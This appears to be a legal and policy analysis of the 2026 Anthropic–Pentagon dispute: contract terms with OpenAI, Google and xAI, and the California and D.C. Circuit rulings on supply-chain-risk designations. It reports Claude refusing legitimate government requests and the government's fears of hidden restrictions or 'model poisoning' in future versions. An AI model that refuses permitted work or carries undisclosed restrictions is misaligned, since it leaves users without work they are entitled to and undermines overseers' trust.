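A contract that relies on existing law gives less protection if a later government weakens the law. OpenAI says the old standards would still apply to its models because its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today." *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines that claim.

The published extracts of OpenAI's contract only partly support this claim. They date the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing such weapons before use. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If Hegseth rewrote the policy to stop requiring human control in some situation, the contract's limit would, on the natural reading, no longer apply there. The contract also cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance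 Act of 1978, but the year is part of the law's name and does not specify a version, and Congress has amended the law many times since. A clause that OpenAI has not published may settle the question in its favour.

### Google, xAI and the later agreements

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed. Hegseth announced the plan to deploy Grok during a speech at SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the plan as covering both classified and unclassified networks. xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February, shortly before Anthropic's deadline.

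In April 2026, Google agreed to supply models for classified work. The agreement reportedly allows any lawful government purpose. It also reportedly says that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which were Anthropic's two concerns, but it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection AI. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) write that the deals made after Anthropic's exclusion appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models, but they doubt that it has found an adequate replacement for Claude. Having more suppliers makes each one easier to replace, so the next company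 that objects to a military use will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had when Claude was the only model on the most sensitive networks.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained Pentagon AI contracts, including one for OpenAI's classified work. In September it was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents for the other companies.

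### The terms compared

| Question | Anthropic's earlier limits | OpenAI's agreement with the March wording | GSA's civilian clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the government do? | Anything the usage policy does not forbid | Anything lawful, within the limits below | March draft: anything lawful. June draft: only what the contract is for |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | No specific limit |
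| Autonomous weapons | No lethal use without human involvement | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No specific limit |
| Who decides what is lawful? | The government, but the two limits apply either way | The extracts name nobody, so in practice the Pentagon's lawyers decide first | The drafts name nobody, so in practice the agency decides first |
| What if the law changes? | The two limits stay the same | OpenAI expects today's standards to continue, but the wording is unclear | Under the March draft, permitted uses would have changed with the law |
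| Who can see the use? | The Pentagon and its contractors, but not Anthropic | The Pentagon, OpenAI's filters and OpenAI's cleared staff | The agency, and the supplier's staff only where necessary |

### Whether OpenAI's terms protect as much

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The claim is reasonable for surveillance, since the March wording covers the deliberate monitoring of even one American, while Anthropic's limit covered only mass surveillance. But OpenAI's contract is clearly weaker on weapons, because the Pentagon can change the policy that the limit depends on.

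OpenAI's best argument is that it has technical means of enforcing its limits, which Anthropic did not have. OpenAI runs its model on cloud servers with filters it can update, including classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. It also has engineers with security clearances working with the government, and its safety researchers are involved too. A company with that access is much more likely to notice a breach than one that has only a promise in a contract.

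Filters are less useful when a use is forbidden only in certain legal circumstances. Suppose an analyst asks the model which phones were near two addresses on the same night. A classifier can recognise this as a search of location data, but it may be unable to tell whether the phones belong to Americans, where the data came from or whether a court approved the search. OpenAI's staff might find out by asking the analyst, if the analyst is allowed to tell them.

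The published extracts also don't cover what happens when a filter blocks a lawful request. OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters, but the Pentagon has a contract for all lawful purposes and could complain that it is not getting what it paid for. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the Pentagon wanted a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." The request suggests that the Pentagon would oppose the filter in such a dispute. It doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed to the request, and the company has denied supplying models without guardrails.

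OpenAI is confident that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, mainly because such weapons would need a model running on the device itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a distant data centre could pick targets and send them to it. Restricting OpenAI's models to the cloud keeps them out of the weapon, but whether a person is involved in the decision still depends on the contract and Pentagon policy.

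OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. Ordinary federal contracts usually require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, though agreements for prototypes can set different rules. The greater obstacle is political, because OpenAI would have to accuse the Pentagon of breaking its word, possibly during a war, after seeing Hegseth exclude a competitor for refusing a contract term. In his leaked memo, Amodei had called OpenAI's arrangements "safety theater." He went too far, since the filters and cleared staff are real and are more than he had obtained for his own company. But they may do little good if OpenAI is afraid to use them.

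OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. It also asked the government to settle the dispute and offer every AI company the same terms. OpenAI said it signed partly to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI industry. But the deal also gave the Pentagon another supplier on the day it banned Anthropic, which made the ban easier to carry out.

### Employees who supported Anthropic

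In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its California lawsuit. They signed as individuals. They argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another company's model instead of punishing Anthropic, and that the punishment would discourage people in the industry from speaking openly about the risks of AI. They also argued that, with no law governing these uses of AI, the limits developers set are an important protection against serious misuse.

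The brief carries some weight because the signers' employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion. It is weaker evidence of views across the industry, since a few dozen people signed it and the two companies employ many thousands. It also conflicts with the agreements those companies made, which leave most decisions about lawful use to the government.

At least one senior employee left over the issue. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March and said the company had given too little thought to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation. OpenAI had announced the stronger surveillance wording several days earlier.

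## The California ruling that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9, 2026. The case about Section 3252 went to Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee at the federal trial court in San Francisco. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly every claim. This is a final ruling without trial, which a judge can give only when the material facts are not in dispute. The government had not responded to most of Anthropic's evidence, which probably mattered as much to the outcome as the law did.

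Lin decided whether the government had acted lawfully towards a supplier that refused to let its AI guide weapons. She did not decide whether AI should be used this way or whether a supplier may forbid it.

### The March injunction

Lin had already blocked the government's measures once, in the preliminary injunction of March 26, when Anthropic only had to show that it was likely to win. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). She also called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Gold and Cole, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic*).

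The injunction restored Anthropic to its position before the posts of February 27, but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. Lin delayed it for a week so the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed on April 2 but never asked for the stay, and the Ninth Circuit later paused the appeal at both sides' request.

Parloff (2026) covered the final hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* live for Lawfare on July 30. Lin began by saying that the government's evidence was much the same as in March or, if anything, worse.

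### Three actions, one statute

Anthropic challenged three actions, which differed greatly in their reach:

| Action | Date (2026) | What it ordered | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president's directive | February 27 | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology for good, with up to six months for some to phase it out | Trump's post named none |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | February 27 | No company that does business with the military may do any business with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded |
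| The formal designation | Signed March 3, delivered March 4 | The Pentagon must exclude Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from work on national security systems | Section 3252 |

Agencies quickly obeyed the president's directive. The State Department told staff in a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude.

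The government's lawyer, James Harlow, told Lin not to treat the defendants as one, since the president and the defense secretary have different powers. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the actions came within days of each other and could not sensibly be separated. Lin considered the actions as a whole, which hurt the government because she could then use the insults in the two posts as evidence of the motive behind the drily worded designation.

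Only the designation had a statute behind it. Congress wrote what is now Section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that a global technology market would let attackers slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The law allows the defense secretary to skip the usual debarment procedures, but he has to satisfy other conditions:

- The threat comes from an adversary. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."
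- The adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system in order to spy on it, disrupt it or make it work less well.
- The target is a "covered system," one that serves national security, such as a weapon, a command network or an intelligence database.
- After consulting procurement officials, the secretary finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
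- He notifies the relevant committees of Congress and explains which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Even a properly made designation affects only covered systems and the technology that goes into them. It does not give the secretary power over other agencies, or over what a contractor buys for unrelated work.

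### Michael's memorandum and the missing backdoor

The only analysis behind the designation was Michael's four-page memo of March 2. He wrote that the dealings with Anthropic had begun as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and explained why the risk had grown. He complained about Anthropic's contract terms and its hostility in the press. He also complained that the company had asked for a say in operational decisions and used the talks for publicity, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation.

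His technical claims were more alarming. He wrote that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain backdoors.

Michael did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this to a model it had already delivered. The company's chief science officer and its head of public sector work said in sworn statements that it could not, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

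The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the government's explanation then changed. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later left this out and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and warning instead of "model poisoning," in which Anthropic would hide a flaw or restriction in a future version before delivering it.

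That danger is more plausible than a remote off switch, because a developer does control how it trains a model. But every AI developer has that control, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government also did not claim that its audit of Claude had found anything malicious. Its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

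### The case for distrust

At the July hearing, Harlow argued that trust was a legitimate military concern. An inspector can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specifications, he said, but an AI model is too large and opaque for that. He added that the Pentagon regularly needs new versions, and each one could contain a restriction that the developer has not disclosed. Lin asked whether drones were so different, since each shipment might contain altered software. Harlow said they were, because nobody can inspect a model the way they can inspect hardware or even ordinary software.

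Harlow accepted that a loss of trust would not be enough without "articulable facts" to support it. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the all-lawful-uses clause, its public account of the negotiations, the hostile staff memo that leaked in March, and an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. He also cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with Claude in 2025. Lin asked whether the executive might only have wanted to know if Claude was suitable for the job. Harlow said the record ruled that out, but that the details were not appropriate for a public hearing. Lin later found that the record did not show what the executive had been worried about.

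Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a better argument than the government did. Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. He accepts that national security can't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." In his view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

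A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know beforehand what the system will refuse to do. The public health agency's experience shows that a model can turn away a legitimate user without anyone intending harm. Mongan's best argument at the hearing was that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything and then do the damage quietly, instead of taking a public stand. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was planning sabotage, but it doesn't answer Thayer's version of the concern, because an honest supplier's product can still fail a commander.

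Lin answered that the Pentagon could already remove Claude from its systems under normal procurement law, and Anthropic had offered to help. The health agency had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. A commander's need for certainty also can't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes army boots couldn't use it for payroll.

Lin's answer on subcontractors is less complete. The government said that normal procurement powers would not stop another company from building Claude into a weapon system. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem, and she pointed to the rule that limits subcontracts with debarred companies. But that rule has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, and debarment requires misconduct or some other serious cause, which probably doesn't include refusing a contract term. The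 Pentagon could perhaps have written a restriction into its own contracts for sensitive systems, and it never explained why that would have been inadequate.

### Speech, or just a refusal to sell

The government's main answer to the retaliation claim was that it had responded to the company's conduct rather than its speech. On this view, a company that rejects a contract term is refusing to sell on the buyer's conditions, and it can't turn a business dispute into a constitutional one by talking to reporters. If every supplier that lost a contract after a public argument could sue, the Pentagon would have trouble managing its purchases.

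Lin agreed that the Pentagon may respond to a refusal by buying elsewhere. But she found that Anthropic had also spoken about a matter of great public importance, the limits on government use of advanced AI. She relied partly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's pay negotiations with a state as a matter of public concern. She also treated Anthropic's private statements to the Pentagon as speech on that subject, because the company had explained the practical and moral reasons for its limits.

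The judge did not hold that the refusal itself was speech. A company that refused the same clause without giving reasons would therefore have a much weaker First Amendment claim, though it could still use the arguments about notice and the statute. This makes it legally safer for AI companies to explain a safety limit than to impose one without comment, even if the explanation irritates officials more.

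The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. To judge its motive, Lin looked first at its own statements. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Because the private emails had been polite and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, she concluded that they must have meant public pressure. In his memo, Michael complained more than once about Anthropic's statements to the press. Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before his department began the process of justifying it, which she thought made sense only as a way to make a public example of the company.

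The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its lawyers had one strong argument, which was that Amodei had written about AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only after he rejected the clause. They could also point to Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24, which made the designation depend on whether Anthropic signed.

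Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, and no document mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public.
- Hegseth first threatened the designation after weeks of press coverage, and he and Trump announced the measures the day after Amodei published his refusal.
- Michael kept negotiating privately until March 4, so the contract terms by themselves did not seem to have made Anthropic an unacceptable partner.
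- The government had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company.

Her last reason is the weakest, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way out. The lack of earlier documents is much better evidence. The only document from before the posts was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after the ultimatum, and she found no support in it for the risks Michael described.

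### Customer or sovereign

The government also asked Lin to use the more lenient Pickering balancing test, which applies when it acts as a customer. Lin refused because Pickering cases involve decisions such as ending a contract or not awarding one, whereas here the government had banned a company from all federal work and told private businesses to stay away from it.

At the hearing, Lin had tested the point with a hypothetical drone maker. Harlow said that Pickering would still apply if the government ended the company's contract as a message to other contractors. Lin then asked what would happen if the government put up a billboard warning everyone not to do business with the company, and Harlow admitted that this was closer to regulation.

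Lin explained that the government would also lose under Pickering because, although it had a strong interest in protecting military systems, its measures went far beyond what that interest could justify. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email and the government's continuing talks about the company's newer Mythos model also contradicted the fear of sabotage. She said this case differed from the Ninth Circuit's recent ruling against the federal employees' union because the hostile language here was in the government's orders themselves.

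### The right to answer first

Anthropic's due process claim did not depend on the government's motives. Under a doctrine called "stigma-plus," damage to a company's reputation entitles it to advance notice only if it also loses some right or legal status. Lin cited *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), about a law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid shops to sell them alcohol. Similarly, the government had publicly called Anthropic a security threat and taken away its right to be considered for federal work.

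Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk before it was blacklisted. The government replied that the company could have asked for reconsideration afterwards or gone to court. Lin said the government can delay that chance to respond only in a real emergency, such as when a terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it, but the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude.

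The government also argued that Section 3252 allows it to keep information about a designation secret, but it had filed the entire record on the court's public docket, which weakened the argument.

Notice might well have made a difference. Michael's central fear was about access that Anthropic did not have, and the company's engineers could have explained this quickly. Their explanation might not have changed Hegseth's mind, but it would have made the designation much harder to defend.

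### Why the designation failed under the statute

Lin first addressed Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings. The government no longer defended the ban, but in March it had declined to agree to an order blocking it, and Hegseth never withdrew it. His lawyers asked Lin to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote. She answered that a cabinet secretary had issued an unqualified order, effective immediately, and that companies had good reason to obey it.

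The designation itself raised the more important legal question of what counts as a supply chain risk. Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto," and that this met the definition in Section 3252. Lin read the definition as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, in a contract the Pentagon could reject. She reasoned that if stubbornness or awkward questions could make a supplier an adversary, the secretary could use the law against almost anyone he found difficult.

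The government's best textual argument rests on the phrase "otherwise subvert" and on the reference to "hostile elements" in the Pentagon's old instructions. A supplier that secretly trained its own rules into a weapon system could fairly be said to subvert it. But the government needed a reason to expect secrecy from a company that had been so open about its demands, and Lin found none, even with the greatest possible deference to the Pentagon's expertise. When the Washington judges upheld the other designation in September, they said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but read the statute in their own case differently, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

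Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss the alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, not from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that a 2025 reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulation. The substitution mattered because Michael was also negotiating against Anthropic.

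The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was plainly committed to his decision. Lin thought Hegseth or Congress might have acted differently with fuller information.

Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it lacked a reasoned basis. Michael had finished his memo one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed it a day later. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to start with a preferred outcome, but that agency had spent about six weeks reconsidering the matter. Lin found *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) more relevant. In that case, the Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

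Her findings on procedure are probably the hardest to overturn, because they depend on missing documents and government concessions. But procedural faults are also the easiest for the Pentagon to fix, and Harlow told her that if the designation had any, the Pentagon would probably correct them and reach the same decision. Her findings on motive and on the meaning of "supply chain risk" would stand in the way of that.

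### What Anthropic lost, and what it won

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products. It had mentioned several procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent, a president who violates a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Lin instead rejected Trump's directive because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could order a similar ban for a neutral reason and after fair notice.

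Anthropic also lost some claims against individual agencies. Five of them, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only interim steps, so Anthropic lost its claims against them under a law that bars unauthorised agency sanctions. It still won its constitutional claims against those five. Four other defendants, including the Federal Reserve Board, had done nothing to carry out the directive, and Lin ruled in their favour on every claim.

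She set out the remedy in a separate order the same day. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she cancelled the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the orders nine agencies had issued to carry out the president's directive. She also permanently barred the participating agencies from enforcing these measures and told them to withdraw their instructions to staff. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* adds that she sent the designation back to the Pentagon, which may reconsider it within the limits of her ruling.

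The government wanted the designation to stay in force while the Pentagon fixed it. The D.C. Circuit had allowed this for Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, nine days earlier. Lin refused because the faults in Hesai's case were only procedural. She also refused to delay her order by a week, because the government had not sought an emergency stay in the spring, had obeyed the March injunction for five months, and could not name any harm it had suffered.

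The order did not restore Anthropic's Pentagon business. Lin expressly left the Pentagon free to decline the company's products and to change suppliers lawfully, and Harlow had told her in July that the department would finish removing Claude by September 30. The exclusion under Section 4713 also remained in force, because only the D.C. Circuit could review it. The order did protect the rest of Anthropic's business. Defence contractors could again use Claude for work unrelated to the government without breaking an order from Hegseth, and civilian agencies could keep using it.

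The government had 60 days, until October 26, to appeal the final judgment. Its earlier appeal concerned only the March injunction, which the permanent injunction had replaced. The Clearinghouse's summary of October 19 listed the Ninth Circuit case as ongoing and did not mention a new appeal.

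## The Washington ruling that upheld Anthropic's exclusion

On September 25, 2026, four weeks after Judge Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The court considered much the same facts as Lin, including Emil Michael's four-page memo. But it applied Section 4713, which has broader wording than Section 3252, and it was more willing to trust the Pentagon's view of the risk. It also disagreed with Lin about why Hegseth had acted.

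### What Section 4713 requires

Section 4713 lets the head of an agency refuse to buy information technology from a particular supplier and stop other contractors from using that supplier in the agency's work. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists among the case documents, sets out the conditions:

- The agency head gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond.
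- The agency head then makes a written finding that national security requires the exclusion, because it would lower the supply chain risk.
- The same document must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
- It must also specify which kinds of restriction the agency may impose.

The statute defines supply chain risk as the danger that "any person" might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function," take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, at almost any stage from design to retirement. The person's aim must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it. Section 3252 has a similar list but refers to an "adversary" and ends with "otherwise subvert."

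An agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice after finding that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem. Hegseth used this procedure, so Anthropic learned of the exclusion after it had taken effect.

### The refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. On April 8, Katsas and Judges Karen Henderson and Neomi Rao refused, because they thought a "relatively contained" loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about the military's AI supply during a war. Their ruling was four pages long, compared with 43 for Lin's March injunction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

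The first half of that balance was more reasonable than it may sound, because Lin's injunction had already lifted the restrictions on the rest of Anthropic's business and the exclusion at issue in Washington affected only Pentagon work. The second half was overstated. A stay would mainly have let other contractors keep using Claude in their Pentagon work, without forcing the Pentagon itself to buy or use it. But a judge could reasonably hesitate to allow even that in the sixth week of a war.

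The judges did agree that Anthropic had raised substantial objections, and they set a fast schedule. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May 19 hearing, Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach." Katsas asked Anthropic's lawyer hard questions.

By then Anthropic was also asking the Pentagon to reconsider. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, the company told the court on June 4 that it had received the Pentagon's decision, and the exclusion stayed in place. The judges combined Anthropic's second petition with its first and asked for more briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

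### The evidence that satisfied the majority

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. Trump had appointed both. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude was a security risk, and much of that support came from Anthropic's own account of how it makes Claude safe.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that these principles include balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Katsas also quoted Amodei, who had described the training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality." AI safety researchers would see this as an attempt to make a model behave well in situations nobody anticipated. For a military buyer, it also means a private company's values partly determine what the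 product will do.

The majority pointed out that Claude had refused government requests more than once. The requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic later fixed these problems. That makes the refusals better evidence that a developer's safety training can unintentionally block legitimate work than that Anthropic would obstruct the Pentagon on purpose, for which they are poor evidence.

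The third piece of evidence was the exchange about the Maduro raid. Katsas described it as a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a continuing operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Katsas went further than Lin, who had found too little in the record to tell what the company's executive was worried about.

The government no longer argued that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could build new restrictions into later versions. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage," MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon reduces this danger by testing each version before approving it, but no test can cover every request a model might receive in a war.

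The two courts also differed on how much to trust the Pentagon. The majority said that judges owe "more deference" to officials on "assessments of national security," according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Under that standard, Hegseth had to show only that his worry was reasonable, not that Claude was likely to fail.

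### What "otherwise manipulate" means

Anthropic's main argument was that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, so the definition of supply chain risk should not cover an American company that states its restrictions openly.

The majority used dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" can mean to arrange, operate or control something with skill, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. Anthropic clearly meets those definitions because it trains Claude to decline certain requests. Katsas wrote that the statute concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought it was a "certainty," not just a risk, that the company would manipulate Claude, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

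Some of the wording supports him. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate," and it wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "adversary." Because of these differences, the majority could accept Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive and still rule for the Pentagon.

Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She relied on the ordinary legal principle that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. A sign that bans "knives, guns or other objects" in a courtroom does not ban handbags. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," she read it as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." In her view, Anthropic did not fit the definition because it had deceived nobody. She also found support in the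 law's history. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind contradict the dictionary reading.

Henderson's reading makes no word redundant. If "manipulate" means "control," then anyone who sabotages a product also manipulates it, and Congress had no need to mention sabotage. The majority's definition also covers almost every software company, since they all control how their products work. But a completely honest supplier can still sell something the military cannot rely on, and under her reading the Pentagon would have to handle that with its ordinary purchasing powers.

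### A supplier that openly enforces its licence

Suppose a company called Corran sells route-planning software to the army. The contract allows 500 users, and the software locks out any beyond that limit.

On the majority's reading, Corran is a supply chain risk because it controls how the software operates in order to deny access, whatever its reasons. National Law Review makes a similar point about a supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying, or that can send software updates. Henderson would say that Corran is enforcing a term the army agreed to. If Corran had secretly programmed the software to fail on missions its owners disliked, it would be a supply chain risk on both readings.

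Corran has some protection even under the majority's reading, because the army must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Buying more licences would be an obvious alternative. But how much this protects Corran depends on how willing judges are to examine the army's findings.

The dissent is harder to defend if Corran never dealt with the army, and another contractor built Corran's software into a targeting system. Corran's standard licence openly forbids some kinds of target. The army has no contract with Corran to end, so on Henderson's reading it would have to tell the main contractor to use something else and write that into the main contract. This would probably work, though more slowly than one order covering every contractor.

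The majority's reading also applies to the AI companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. If a supplier's reasons don't matter, OpenAI's filters fit the definition as well as Claude's training does. OpenAI is safe from exclusion mainly because the Pentagon is satisfied with it. Henderson warned that a contractor in such a dispute will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

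She may have overstated the risk for most suppliers, since the Pentagon loses a product it wanted when it excludes a company. Katsas was also describing a specific fear, that Anthropic would use training to block work the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes that passage. Another court could limit the ruling to suppliers that have refused a term the government considers essential, but the majority's definition doesn't include that limit.

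### Milder measures

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts, which would have removed Claude without labeling the company a security threat. The majority replied that ending the contracts and giving the same reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. The judges also noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

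Neither reply is very convincing. An agency that ends a contract for convenience does not have to give reasons, and other contractors do not have to act on its decision. The valuation shows that investors expected Anthropic to grow, but not what it would have been worth without the designation.

The majority had a better argument about the work involved. Claude was in many Pentagon systems, and officials would have had to examine each one to decide where Claude could safely stay. Hegseth preferred a "clean break," and the judges accepted that a case-by-case review would bring delay, expense and uncertainty. Lin had faulted him for not considering any alternative under Section 3252, but the Washington judges were more willing to accept his conclusion because they saw a sensible reason for it.

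### Urgency and the right to respond

The majority accepted that the matter was urgent because the war with Iran had begun within days of the breakdown in talks. A military that doubts one of its tools has good reason to act quickly at the start of a war. But the Pentagon was using Claude in that war and gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. The usual 30 days' notice would have ended in early April, almost five months before the removal deadline. The majority answered that the Pentagon's continued work with Anthropic was limited.

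The court also held that even if Hegseth should have given notice first, the error was harmless, because Anthropic responded afterwards and did not change his mind. That reasoning would excuse almost any official who refuses to reconsider. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before he signed it, so his later refusal to reverse it is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard from Anthropic first.

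The majority held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards satisfied the Constitution. Anthropic thinks this contradicts the court's own precedents. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the State Department must give notice before it labels a group a foreign terrorist organisation, unless it shows that advance notice would harm security. Anthropic complains that an American company with a long record of serving the government has received less protection than that ruling requires for such groups.

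### Why the majority found no retaliation

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion had seriously harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years, had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI, and acted only when Anthropic refused the all-lawful-uses clause.

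This argument about timing is strong, and Lin answered it less well than most of the government's points. But its strength depends largely on which speech a judge has in mind. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology." That speech went back years and had little to do with the contract. Lin was thinking mainly of what Anthropic said in early 2026 about its two limits and its talks with the Pentagon. Hegseth and Michael had complained about those statements.

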